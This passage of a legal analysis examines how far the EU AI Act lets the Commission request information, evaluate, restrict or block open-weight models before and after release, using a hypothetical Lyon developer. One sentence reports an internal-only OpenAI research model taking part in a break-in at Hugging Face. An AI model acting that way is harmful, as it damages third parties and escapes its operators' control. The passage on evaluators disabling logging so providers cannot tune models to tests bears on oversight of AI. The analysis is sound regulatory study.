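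Article 91 also limits what the Commission can ask. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. In competition law, where similar rules apply, the Court of Justice in 2016 annulled a Commission demand for information from the cement maker HeidelbergCement because the Commission had explained its suspicions too vaguely. A request for everything a company knows about an unreleased model would probably fail for the same reason, while a request for the compute estimate and planned release date of a model the company has said it will publish is much more likely to survive a challenge.

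The European Commission evidently believes that it can request information during training. In its guidelines, it warns providers that do not follow the Code to expect more requests for information throughout a model's lifecycle, which it defines as starting with pre-training. But the guidelines only encourage "close informal cooperation" while a model is in training, which suggests that the Commission would rather rely on goodwill at that stage than have a court rule on whether it has this power.

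Even a lawful request does not bar the company from publishing. If the Commission asked on 20 May for test results by 10 June, the company could upload the weights on 1 June and still answer on time. It would risk a fine for false or incomplete answers, but Article 91 does not penalise a release before the deadline. The AI Office may also open a structured dialogue with the company before sending the request, which could use up some of the remaining days.

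### Use inside the company

Using a model internally may legally count as placing it on the market. Developers often use new models internally well before release. Pistillo notes that OpenAI's staff had access to GPT-4 for six months before the public did. If internal use counts, the Act's duties could start long before a company publishes any weights, without any need to argue that the Act reaches models during training.

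The question became pressing in 2026, after OpenAI reported that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in at Hugging Face. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that the Act may cover models that their developers never release. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also in Lawfare, concludes that the Act required this incident to be reported but may not require reports of future ones.

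The main argument relies on Recital 97. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into the provider's own AI system and then puts that system into service. A provider can put a system into service by using it itself. Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive because employees seldom work with bare weights and instead use a model inside a system that gives it tools and permissions, such as a coding assistant. So if the Lyon company's programmers start using an assistant built on the new model on 15 April, the company has put a system into service, and under the recital the model counts as placed on the market from that day.

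The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Its next sentence greatly narrows that exception by providing that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". In its questions and answers, the European Commission read the two sentences together and concluded that the exception does not cover systemic-risk models. On that reading, the Lyon company could not rely on the exception even if its staff used the model only to sort their own email. The Commission is more cautious in its later guidelines, where the examples of placing on the market include internal use only if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

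A more direct argument treats a company's own use of a model as supplying it in the course of business. Pistillo supports it with an EU regulation on another subject, under which commercial activity includes use in a trader's own business. But he doubts that this argument respects the natural meaning of "placing on the market", and points out that it would remove most of the difference between that term and "putting into service". The argument from Recital 97 avoids this problem, but it relies on a recital to extend a definition in a binding article. Both arguments also require some use in the EU, so they might not cover an American developer whose European staff never used the model. Pistillo thinks it is unclear how courts will interpret this requirement.

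Article 2(6) also exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads the Act as covering a model once it is deployed internally, unless this exemption applies, but not covering research and testing before then.

Whether the duties applied before an open release would depend on facts that only the company knows. If the Lyon company only tested the model in April, internal use would not bring the duties forward. If its programmers relied on the model to build the company's products, the duties could have applied for more than six weeks before the upload, and a signatory's Model Report would have been due in April. The AI Office would need to hear about the internal use from the company or from someone who worked there. If it did, the company would have to give it documents and answers, but could keep to its release date.

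### Hosted access first, weights later

Nobody disputes that the duties apply when a provider sells access to a model in the EU and publishes the weights later. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 2 in that order, opening it to paying users of the social network X in August 2024 and publishing the weights on 23 August 2025. In between, the weights stayed on servers under xAI's control. A regulator with powers in force during such a period could have the provider correct the only copy, without having to settle whether the Act applies to models in training.

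xAI uploaded Grok 2's weights three weeks after the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, so its deadline for compliance depends on whether the upload was a new placing on the market. If it was not, xAI has until 2 August 2027, assuming that people in the EU had access to the model from its release in 2024. If it was, xAI had to comply in full on the day of the upload. Outside estimates put the model's training above 10^25 operations, so full compliance would have included the systemic-risk duties.

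The Act's definition of placing on the market favours xAI, because it means the *first* making available of a model, and by August 2025 Grok 2 had been available for a year. The European Commission regards a model as the same model throughout its development, availability and use, and it applies the longer deadline for older models to their entire lifecycle. Musk called the published version Grok 2.5, but this probably makes no difference, because under the Commission's approach any further training by xAI after the original pre-training run would belong to the same model.

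The better view is that the upload was a further supply of a model already on the market, but there are two arguments against it. One is that the guidelines list the first upload to a public repository and the first access through a programming interface as separate examples of placing on the market, so each channel might have its own first placing. However, the Commission asks readers to interpret the examples in line with the Act's definitions, which refer to the model and not to the channel. The other argument comes from general product law, under which a manufacturer places each toaster on the market separately, even if it has sold the same design for years. Applied to files, that rule would make every download a new placing, and the word "first" would mean very little.

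Under the Commission's broad idea of a lifecycle, duties start earlier for new models, but a provider can also publish the weights of an older model in 2026 and have until 2027 to comply. This is awkward because the risk of an open release changes most when the provider uploads the weights, yet when the duties start depends on when it first offered hosted access.

For models that first reached the market after 2 August 2025, the duties already apply when the weights are published, but the Code's deadlines pose a difficulty. A signatory that starts with hosted access delivers its Model Report at that point. If it justified the release partly by the filters on its servers, publishing the weights would undermine that justification, and Measure 7.6 would require an update to the report. Under the European Commission's text, the provider must complete the update before release when "a deliberate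 change to a model" triggered it. Publishing the weights changes what people can do with a model without changing its parameters, so a signatory could argue that it need only update the report within a reasonable time.

The Code says it should be interpreted in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and on that basis the update should come before publication. But even a signatory that accepts this could confirm the new report on a Monday morning, publish the weights that afternoon and give the AI Office access to the report the following Monday.

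## The view that powers over a published file come too late

Anyone could have downloaded the weights during the week before the AI Office could open that report. Sceptics about enforcement start from this problem and have few objections to the Act's wording.

*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, makes this case. It calls the Act's treatment of open-source models sensible but objects that a ban would have to work on a file that spreads freely across mirrors, torrents and repositories in several jurisdictions. The paper also mentions, for another purpose, a contrasting case. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to take two models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable 5, offline worldwide, three days after Fable 5's public release. Customers had only hosted access to the models, so one order to one company was enough.

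CEPS thinks open models reach the abilities of the best closed ones about six months later. A month after CEPS wrote this, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that developers ranked above Fable 5 on a blind coding leaderboard, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. If open models stay this close to closed ones, more of the models that a regulator might urgently want to recall will be open ones, which it cannot recall.

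Cerqueira Da Costa (2026), in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, an article for the website Euro Prospects, is more concerned with regulators' leverage over developers. Foreign companies often follow EU rules because they want European customers. A developer that gives its weights away loses no sales when Europeans stop downloading them, and if it has no office or assets in the EU, regulators have nothing to seize. He thinks the developers of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi fit this description exactly. That seems too strong, since DeepSeek also runs a hosted chatbot and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, sells cloud computing in Europe.

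Cerqueira Da Costa's argument applies to developers who would ignore an order, but CEPS's point about copying applies even to the Lyon company. That company would obey every order but could not retrieve copies of the weights that others had already made.

### What "withdraw" and "recall" could mean for weights

Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission may request that providers "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Withdrawal is any measure "aiming to prevent" a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall applies once deployers have the system, and is any measure aiming to return it to its provider, take it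 out of service or disable its use. A court would probably apply these definitions to models, but they fit weights badly.

Suppose the Lyon company publishes the model on 1 June and agrees on 20 June to withdraw it. It can delete its download page and ask hosting sites to remove their copies. But if it used a standard open-source licence, anyone who has a copy already has permission to share it, and deleting the page probably does not cancel that permission. Someone who re-uploads the weights under the original name is unlikely to count as the model's provider. That person is not a distributor either, because the definition in Article 3(7) covers only those who supply AI systems.

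Recall is even harder. Returning a file achieves nothing if the user keeps a copy, and the company cannot disable the model remotely. Each user could take the model out of service, but the company cannot make them do so and often does not know who they are. The definition of recall also covers only systems made available to deployers, and Article 3(4) excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes from that term. If the same limit applied to models, a recall would not cover hobbyists.

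Both definitions depend on what a measure aims to do, so the company might comply in full by posting a notice that asks everyone to delete the weights, even if nobody did.

The Commission's public statements have not distinguished between models that a company hosts and models whose weights have been published. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, who said on 11 September 2026 that in extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He was answering a question about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. OpenAI runs those on servers it controls, so a recall could mean switching them off.

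### What Italy did about DeepSeek

CEPS's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025 and offered a free chatbot through an app and a website. CEPS writes that Italy banned the app within 72 hours while the weights remained freely downloadable, including from Hugging Face. The sequence in the official record is slightly different.

On 28 January Italy's data protection authority, the Garante (2025), asked two DeepSeek companies what personal data they collected and what they had used to train the system, and gave them 20 days to answer. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that EU data protection law did not apply to them, and that they had removed the app from Italian stores (Garante, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, 2025). Reuters' *Italy's privacy watchdog blocks Chinese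 AI app DeepSeek* (2025) confirms that the app was missing from the Apple and Google stores that day.

The Garante issued its order on 30 January, two days after its first question. It acted under Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets an authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. It found, among other breaches, that DeepSeek had not explained its legal basis for each use of data, had kept the data in China without the required safeguards and had no representative in the EU. It ordered the companies to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy while its investigation continued.

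The app had left the stores before the order, and the companies say they removed it themselves. Techdirt's *DeepSeek App Blocked In Italy After Privacy Complaint Under EU's GDPR* says the Garante blocked the downloads, which does not match the order. The website was still working on 30 January for people who had already registered.

The Garante did not mention the weights in its order, and it had little reason to. Its main concern was a service that sent Italians' data to China, and someone who runs R1 on their own computer sends DeepSeek nothing. Techdirt recommends that businesses host the model themselves to protect their data, and notes that DeepSeek's licence allows others to offer the model and that Microsoft had just announced plans to do so. The weights still pose one privacy problem, because if the training data included personal information, a user might be able to extract it with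 the right prompts.

The case is therefore weaker evidence than CEPS suggests, because Italy did not try to remove the weights and the AI Act's duties for model providers did not yet apply. The case does show that a European regulator can get from a first question to a binding order in two days, even against a company that denies being subject to EU law. But the order came ten days after DeepSeek had published the weights. An equally fast order against the file would have come after ten days of copying, so CEPS is probably right about the outcome even though its example does not prove it.

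The Garante's earlier action against ChatGPT supports Cerqueira Da Costa's point about leverage. The Garante blocked the service in spring 2023 and lifted the block a few weeks later, after OpenAI had made changes. OpenAI wanted its Italian users back, while DeepSeek claimed it had never wanted users in Italy.

### What a late order can still achieve

An order that cannot remove every copy of a model might still reduce the number of people who use it. Most people get open models from a few large sites. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) quotes Hugging Face researchers who recall that developers once posted models "just anywhere", which made them hard to find. A model that the main sites remove becomes similarly hard to find.

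Gorwa and Veale also describe the removal of GPT-4chan, a language model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained on posts from a forum notorious for hate speech and uploaded to Hugging Face in 2022. The company had no content policy for such a case. Three days later its chief executive criticised the model but suggested keeping it online with restrictions, and the staff eventually blocked access completely. The episode shows that a host can act within days without an order. We cannot tell from it how many people had already downloaded the model or found it elsewhere afterwards.

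Removal may work better for the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter the file is 2.8 terabytes. Few volunteers will pay to host that for strangers, and few people own machines that can run it. However, torrents spread the cost of distribution among downloaders, and a criminal group or foreign intelligence service could afford the storage.

A fine imposed after one release can make a developer more careful with the next. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. He also cites the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect, and he reports that platforms began to take compliance more seriously even though the early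 cases produced no fines in the first year. Those platforms had large European businesses to protect. Cerqueira Da Costa offers the counterexample of Clearview AI, an American face recognition company that has refused to pay about €100 million in fines from five EU regulators or to delete Europeans' data. The threat of a fine should therefore deter Google or the French developer Mistral from careless publication, but it would have much less effect on a developer with no business in Europe.

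Businesses may also avoid a model that the Commission has asked its provider to withdraw. A bank would have to explain to its auditors why it had built a product on such a model, and could expect no more documentation or updates from the provider. Microsoft's decision to offer DeepSeek's weights is a poor test of this, because nobody had declared them unlawful at the time. The effect seems likely, but it would be strongest on banks and hospitals, and the danger comes from other users.

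### Hosting sites as a point of control

CEPS wants the EU to treat GitHub and Hugging Face as chokepoints for published files and give them duties, though it does not specify which duties. It also thinks a new law is not the answer, which is hard to reconcile with this proposal because Article 93 covers requests to providers and Chapter V puts no duties on hosts. Gorwa and Veale suggest milder rules, written for model hosts, on complaint handling, due process and transparency. They point out that the DSA's heaviest duties start at 45 million monthly users in the EU, while GitHub reported 11 to 12 million in August 2023.

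The EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, which covers product safety checks, might already help. Gorwa and Veale note that it gives authorities power to order takedowns and to require online intermediaries to cooperate. But Article 74 of the AI Act applies the regulation to AI systems, so it is doubtful whether an authority could use it against weights alone.

The strongest legal objection is based on the rules on intermediary liability, which Article 2(5) of the AI Act leaves unchanged. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a host is generally not liable for what users upload unless it knows that something is illegal and fails to act, and governments may not require it to monitor everything it stores. Gorwa and Veale warn that treating hosts as distributors would conflict with these rules.

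Hosts could accept a duty to remove a model on request, but it would take effect only after people had started copying the model. A duty to check models before publication would come early enough, but it comes close to the general monitoring that the DSA forbids. Limiting the checks to very large models might avoid the conflict. However, a host can see a file's size but not the computing power used to train the model, which is the basis for the Act's threshold.

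Industry has a more general objection to fixed duties. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, agree that model platforms are influential intermediaries that the Act "barely contemplates" and that could be pivotal in monitoring risks. But they argue that detailed roles for each kind of company soon become outdated, and they prefer general principles of cooperation, with guidance from the AI Office on what information to share. They wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank, with support from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and Amazon, which has invested in Hugging Face. CERRE states that the sponsors bear no responsibility for the paper's contents.

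Open-source developers object that hosts would have to judge tools by what strangers might do with them. When Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, one user complained that "a model is a tool", and researchers who study hate speech had a legitimate use for this one. A cautious host might remove too much, and determined users would go elsewhere. Gorwa and Veale's list of hosting services already includes Shoggoth, a peer-to-peer system with no content policy and no known home jurisdiction.

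European authorities have begun to look at hosts anyway, over a different harm. In July 2026 the non-profit AI Forensics reported that seven of the nine most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in a photograph on a plain request (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). France's high commissioner for children referred the matter to the Commission and two French authorities (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA capables de créer*). The Commission said it was examining the findings and pointed to both the DSA and the AI Act (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). These tools run on Hugging Face's own platform, so the company can switch them off like any hosted model, but that would not remove the underlying weights from the site.

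### Acting before the file exists in public

Requiring approval before publication would avoid the problem of recall. In September 2023 the American senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the open-source group fast.ai, had argued that summer that licensing would concentrate power in the few companies able to obtain a licence. His objection is serious, but it applies more strongly to licensing development, as the senators proposed, than to checking a finished model before release. Neither requirement answers Cerqueira Da Costa, since a developer who ignores a recall can also publish without approval.

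CEPS puts some hope in preparation instead. If open models reach a dangerous ability six months after closed ones, defenders could use those months to fix the software the open models will be able to attack. Anthropic tried something like this with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos. CEPS worries about who gets such access. Amazon, Apple and Nvidia were among the early participants, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, spent weeks petitioning for a place.

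## Whether the Commission can inspect an unreleased model and forbid its release

An order that reached the Lyon company before 1 June would avoid the problem of recall, because every copy of the weights would still be on the company's own servers. Article 5(3) of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the procedural regulation on evaluations and fines, allows urgent orders that prevent a model from reaching the market. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the enforcement powers began. Industry has raised a serious objection that the Commission had no authority to write Article 5(3).

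### When the AI Office may test a model

Under *Article 92* of the Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether its provider is meeting the Act's obligations, but only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate systemic risks at Union level, and for this it does not need to suspect a breach or send questions first. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member states, but it does not need the Board's consent.

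The AI Office may open a risk investigation after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. Under Article 90, the panel can issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The AI Office can also investigate without an alert, since Article 92 mentions alerts only as one possible trigger.

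Article 92 does not require the model to be on the market, but its use before release still depends on when the Act begins to apply. A compliance check requires obligations that already apply, and a risk investigation requires a systemic-risk model. On the narrow reading, neither exists in April. On the Commission's reading, the AI Office could test the Lyon company's weights from the day they passed the systemic-risk threshold. If the company had notified the Commission in January that the model was going to meet the condition, it would find it awkward to deny that the Office had this power, but it could still argue in court that the Act did not yet apply.

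### Access to weights and internal tools

An unreleased model has no public interface through which outsiders could test it. Article 92(3) lets the Commission request access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which allow one program to send requests to another, or through other suitable technical means, including source code. Article 2 of the procedural regulation lists what these means may include:

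- the model's weights and source code;
- internal access, up to every level that the provider gives its own employees;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while testers interact with the model.

The list is not exhaustive. The Commission must specify the means, conditions and deadline for access in a decision, and the access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives.

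For open weights, this power to inspect a model matters most before release, because afterwards the Commission can download the weights like anyone else. If evaluators had the weights before release, they could fine-tune the model on dangerous examples and see whether its safeguards survived, as some downloaders will do once it is published.

BSA, a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the Commission to remove access to weights from the list (BSA, 2026). It argued that the ability to fine-tune a model far exceeds what a regulator needs, and that API access with audit trails, joint testing or a secure environment under the developer's control would be enough. But tests through an ordinary API would miss the main risk of a model with open weights, which is that anyone can alter it. BSA's alternatives may be enough for a model that will stay on its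 developer's servers.

BSA's concern about custody is stronger, because a leak from an evaluator's computer would amount to an early release, perhaps of a model that the company would have decided to withhold. Evaluators could avoid this by working on the company's own machines, which Article 2 permits. BSA also pointed out that the provider of an open model may have no control over the thousands of places where others host it, but this problem arises only after release.

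Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, wanted evaluators to have each model both with and without its safeguards. The final text does not mention such versions, but it entitles the Commission to all the elements of a model that it needs for the evaluation. If the developer plans to publish the weights, those elements probably include a version without safeguards.

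The Commission may also require a provider to switch off any logging that could record the evaluators' activity. This keeps the provider from learning what they test and adjusting the model accordingly. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) warned that missing logs could make it harder to prove what the evaluators did, and therefore to justify later measures against the provider. This seems especially relevant to an urgent order, which a provider would probably challenge immediately.

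None of this suspends publication. If the AI Office obtained access on 10 May and was still testing on 1 June, the company could upload the weights on schedule.

### Measures worded as requests

If the tests alarmed the AI Office, the Act's remedy would be Article 93. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission may "request" that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the basic duties and the duty to appoint a representative. If an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at Union level, the Commission may also request measures to reduce risk. It may also request that the provider restrict the making available of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

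The request to comply does not cover Article 55, so the Commission could not use it against a company that had skipped its adversarial tests. The Commission would have to either evaluate the model and then ask for risk reduction, or ask for a restriction.

A provider that intentionally or negligently refuses a Commission request risks a fine. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover or €15 million also applies to ignoring an information request or refusing access for an evaluation. Christoph gives a lower limit for those two failures, 1 percent or €7.5 million, but Article 101 contains no such tier. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that the legislators meant fines to back up requested measures, but a company willing to pay the fine could still publish its model.

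It is less clear whether the Commission can request a restriction before anyone outside the company has the model. "Withdraw" and "recall" both imply that the model is already out. The earlier Market Surveillance Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020*, gives national authorities the power to "prohibit or restrict" the making available of a product. Article 93 includes "restrict" but not "prohibit", and the Lyon company's lawyers would argue that the legislators left out prohibition on purpose.

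The Act defines placing on the market as the *first* making available, so the Commission's power to restrict making available should cover a model's first release as well as later ones. The restriction could be partial, with the Commission asking the company to offer hosted access but withhold the weights. That would fit the ordinary meaning of "restrict" and address the danger specific to open weights. If the Act applies to the company before release at all, a partial restriction looks like the most defensible use of Article 93.

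The provider might also agree to delay the release. Under Article 93(3), if the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments during a structured dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. A promise to withhold the weights until outside testers finish could well qualify.

### An order "preventing" a release

Article 5(3) of the procedural regulation goes further than Article 93 because it lets the Commission "order" a measure instead of requesting it, but only under the conditions the article sets.

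The Commission must issue the order before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. Uuk called this limit arbitrary and asked the Commission to drop it, because investigations into complex models are likely to take a long time and a serious risk may appear during one. The Commission kept the limit. If it opened proceedings against the Lyon company on 10 May and discovered a worse danger on 20 May, it could apparently no longer use Article 5(3).

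The situation must be urgent. A release date three days away would surely qualify. Urgency is harder to show when a company has announced no date, even though it could upload the weights without warning.

The urgency must be due to "a risk of serious damage to health, safety requirements, or other grounds" of public interest that the Act covers. The Commission therefore has to show a risk of serious damage, but not that the damage will occur. The wording is awkward because requirements and grounds can't be damaged. The drafters probably joined two older texts. "Urgency due to the risk of serious damage" comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA). The words about health, safety requirements and other grounds closely follow Article 18(3) of the Market Surveillance Regulation, where they describe when an authority may act before hearing the company.

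Article 5(3) gives "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market" as an example of a measure. It also resembles the Market Surveillance Regulation, which lists prevention among the corrective actions for products. This example is the clearest sign in any of these texts that the Commission expects to act before a first release. Uuk evidently read it that way, because he asked for explicit confirmation that the measures apply equally to models already on the market. But the Commission cannot extend the AI Act through its own regulation. If the Act applies only once a model is on the market, "preventing" can refer only to further supply of that model.

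Lastly, the Commission must make a prima facie finding of an infringement of the AI Act, meaning that, on a first look at the evidence, the provider appears to have broken the law. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, mentions only urgency and a risk of serious harm. The omission matters because requiring a breach distinguishes this power from a general power to stop dangerous models.

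### Breaches that can exist before release

| Possible breach | When it would exist | How far it would support an order |
|---|---|---|
| No notification (Article 52) | Two weeks after the provider learns that the model will meet the systemic-risk condition | The timing is fairly certain, but the provider can end the breach by sending the notice |
| No risk assessment or adversarial tests (Article 55) | During training on the Commission's reading, at release on the narrow one | It has the closest link to danger and the least certain legal basis |
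| No authorised representative (Article 54) | Probably only at release, since the provider can appoint one until then | It affects only providers outside the EU and reveals little about the model |
| An unanswered request for information (Article 91) | When the deadline passes | The Commission chooses the deadline, but its request must be lawful |
| Refused access for an evaluation (Article 92) | When the deadline passes | It keeps the Commission from ruling out a danger, but the request must be lawful |

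Article 5(3) does not expressly require the breach to have caused the risk. But EU measures must be proportionate, and a court would probably object if the Commission stopped a release over a late notice unrelated to the danger. Suppose the Lyon company forgot to notify, received an order on 28 May and sent the missing notice the next morning. The Commission could still fine it for the delay, but would struggle to justify keeping the model off the market for that reason alone.

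The Commission would have a much better case for forbidding release if the company had not done the required tests. That breach would be why nobody knew whether the model was safe, and the order could last until the company had done the tests. But the Commission's claim that the duties apply before release is most open to challenge under Article 55, which requires the tests. A refusal to give the Commission access might be the most practical basis for an order. The Commission would request access on the ground of systemic risk, and if the company refused, that would be a breach with a definite date. This still depends on the Act covering the model at that stage.

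A company can also do everything the Act requires and still plan a dangerous release. The Lyon company, for example, might notify on time, test the model thoroughly and find that it gives a novice some real help in making a pathogen. If the company judges that risk acceptable and the AI Office disagrees, the disagreement is not in itself a breach. The Commission could argue that a bad enough judgement breaches Article 55, which requires the company to "mitigate" the risk. That argument might succeed if the company had ignored its own results, but not if competent experts differed over what the results meant. Article 93 fits this case better, because it lets the Commission request risk reduction after an evaluation without finding a breach. The Commission could fine the company for refusing the request, but the request would not be an order.

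### Whether the Commission could give itself this power

CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association of computer and internet companies, asked the Commission to delete Article 5(3). It argued that the AI Act and the Market Surveillance Regulation grant such powers only for AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot go beyond the law it implements.

This objection has considerable support in the texts. The procedural regulation names two legal bases. Under Article 92(6) of the Act, the Commission is to set out arrangements and conditions for evaluations, and an order to stop a release is not part of an evaluation. Under Article 101(6), it is to set out detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards for proceedings that may end in a fine. Banning a company's product does not safeguard the company, and Article 5(3) applies only before those proceedings open. The regulation's preamble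 explains the rules on evaluations, hearings, confidential documents and limitation periods but does not mention interim measures. In *Parliament v Commission* (2014), a case about a European network of employment services, the Court of Justice held that an implementing act may add detail to a law but may not supplement or amend it, even on non-essential points.

When EU legislators wanted the Commission to be able to order interim measures against online platforms, they wrote that power into the law. Article 70 of the Digital Services Act grants it, and Article 74 lets the Commission fine platforms that disobey, as shown in *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* of the copy published by Prighter, a compliance firm. Under *Article 76*, the Commission can add daily payments until the platform complies. The Digital Markets Act, which covers the largest technology companies, also provides for interim measures,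 as Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 20 - 43)* shows. The AI Act came about two years after both laws and contains no such article for models.

| | Digital Services Act | Procedural regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the power | Article 70 of the law itself | Article 5(3) of a Commission implementing regulation |
| Stage | During proceedings | Before the Commission opens proceedings |
| Condition shared by both | Urgency and a prima facie infringement | Urgency and a prima facie infringement |
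| Duration of an order | A specified period, which the Commission can renew | No limit stated |
| Maximum fine for disobeying | 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover | None stated |
| Daily payments to force compliance | Up to 5 percent of average daily turnover | None stated for this purpose |

The Commission's best defence comes from competition law. In *Camera Care* (1980), the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures against companies even though the competition regulation of the time did not mention such measures. The Court reasoned that the Commission's power to end infringements might otherwise become ineffective. The Commission could make the same argument about Article 93, since a request to restrict a model achieves little once the weights are public. Recital 142 of the DSA justifies interim measures by the need to avoid developments that would be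 very difficult to reverse, and publishing open weights is harder to reverse than most of what happens on a social network.

Article 94 of the AI Act also helps the Commission. It gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, which lets an authority act first and hear the company afterwards if the matter is urgent. The legislators therefore seem to have expected some urgent measures against model providers, although Article 94 does not create any. Article 94 also addresses part of CCIA Europe's complaint that Article 5(3) gives providers no right to be heard. The association asked for the rights in Article 18(3), which the AI Act already grants to providers.

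The Court limited *Camera Care* in *Ford* (1984), where it annulled an interim order because the order went beyond anything the Commission could have imposed in its final decision. By that standard, Article 5(3) can hardly allow more than Article 93 does. An order to keep the Lyon company's weights offline while allowing hosted access might survive, because it would urgently impose a restriction that the Commission could request anyway. A complete ban on release would be more likely to be annulled.

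On the whole, the clause looks vulnerable to legal challenge. A court could uphold it by treating it as part of Article 93, and the preceding paragraph, Article 5(2), refers to the section of the Act that contains Article 93. But that would be a generous reading of a new power that appears without explanation in a procedural regulation. The company could argue that the clause is unlawful when it contested an order, without having challenged the whole regulation beforehand. It could also ask the court to suspend the order while the case was pending. With open weights, the ruling on that request might decide whether the model is released, because the company could publish the weights within minutes of a suspension. A judge who understood this would have a strong reason to leave the order in place until the case ended.

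### If the provider publishes anyway

Even a valid interim measure may have no penalty of its own. Article 101 lets the Commission impose fines for infringing the relevant provisions of the AI Act, failing to answer a request for information properly, failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, and failing to give access for an evaluation. It does not list disobeying an interim measure. Because the interim measure would come from the procedural regulation, defying it would not obviously infringe the Act either. Courts expect penalties to have a clear basis in law, and the DSA names this breach explicitly, so it would be hard to read a penalty for it into Article 101.

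The Commission could partly close this gap. It could fine the company for the original breach, such as the missing tests, and treat the company's defiance of the order as a sign that the breach was serious. On the same day as the order, it could also send a request under Article 93 to restrict the model. Ignoring that request would itself be punishable if "restrict" can cover a first release. In that case, the request might put more pressure on the company than the order.

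Daily penalties would be useful against a company that kept a hosted model online in defiance of an order. Uuk pointed out that Article 101 and the draft both mention periodic penalty payments without stating when the Commission may impose them or how large they may be. The final regulation still mentions them without specifying either. The omission matters less for open weights, because a company cannot undo their release even under daily penalties.

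An order would still legally bind the company, and most established companies would obey it. The lack of a penalty would matter more for a developer that intended to publish one model and had little money to lose.

### What the consultation changed

The Commission published its draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. Article 5(3) did not change in substance. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes the draft as having the same grounds of urgency, the same example of preventing a model from reaching the market and the same need for a prima facie infringement. PPC Land (2026) quotes the draft's opening words, "before opening proceedings", which also remain.

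The Commission left the interim measures unchanged but revised other parts of the draft, so it evidently read the objections. The draft let it require a provider to "disable and remove" logging measures, while the final text has only "disable". After several respondents asked for a test of necessity or proportionality, the Commission added the condition that access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. It also lengthened the minimum time for replying to preliminary findings and removed the words "at any time" from its power to reopen closed cases.

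CCIA Europe had asked for the clause to be deleted or, failing that, for the Commission to need evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. Uuk strongly supported the clause, citing the precautionary principle and how quickly a model's failures can spread to the companies that build on it. Neither got the changes they wanted. BSA and the Actuarial Association of Europe commented on access to models but not on interim measures.

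CCIA Europe also warned that such orders could be technically unworkable for open-source models. That is largely true once people have downloaded a model, but before release the company can comply simply by not publishing the weights.

### No routine review before release

The EU has no regular procedure for reviewing models before release, although some press coverage gives the impression that companies must now submit their models to Brussels before launch. The AI Office has to choose a particular model, consult the Board and state its reasons for requesting access. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reported in August 2026 that the Commission can demand to evaluate models before their release in the region. That is defensible on the Commission's reading of the Act, provided that one of the grounds in Article 92 applies. The article also described American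 developers as facing two governments that demand "pre-release review", which wrongly suggests a regular procedure.

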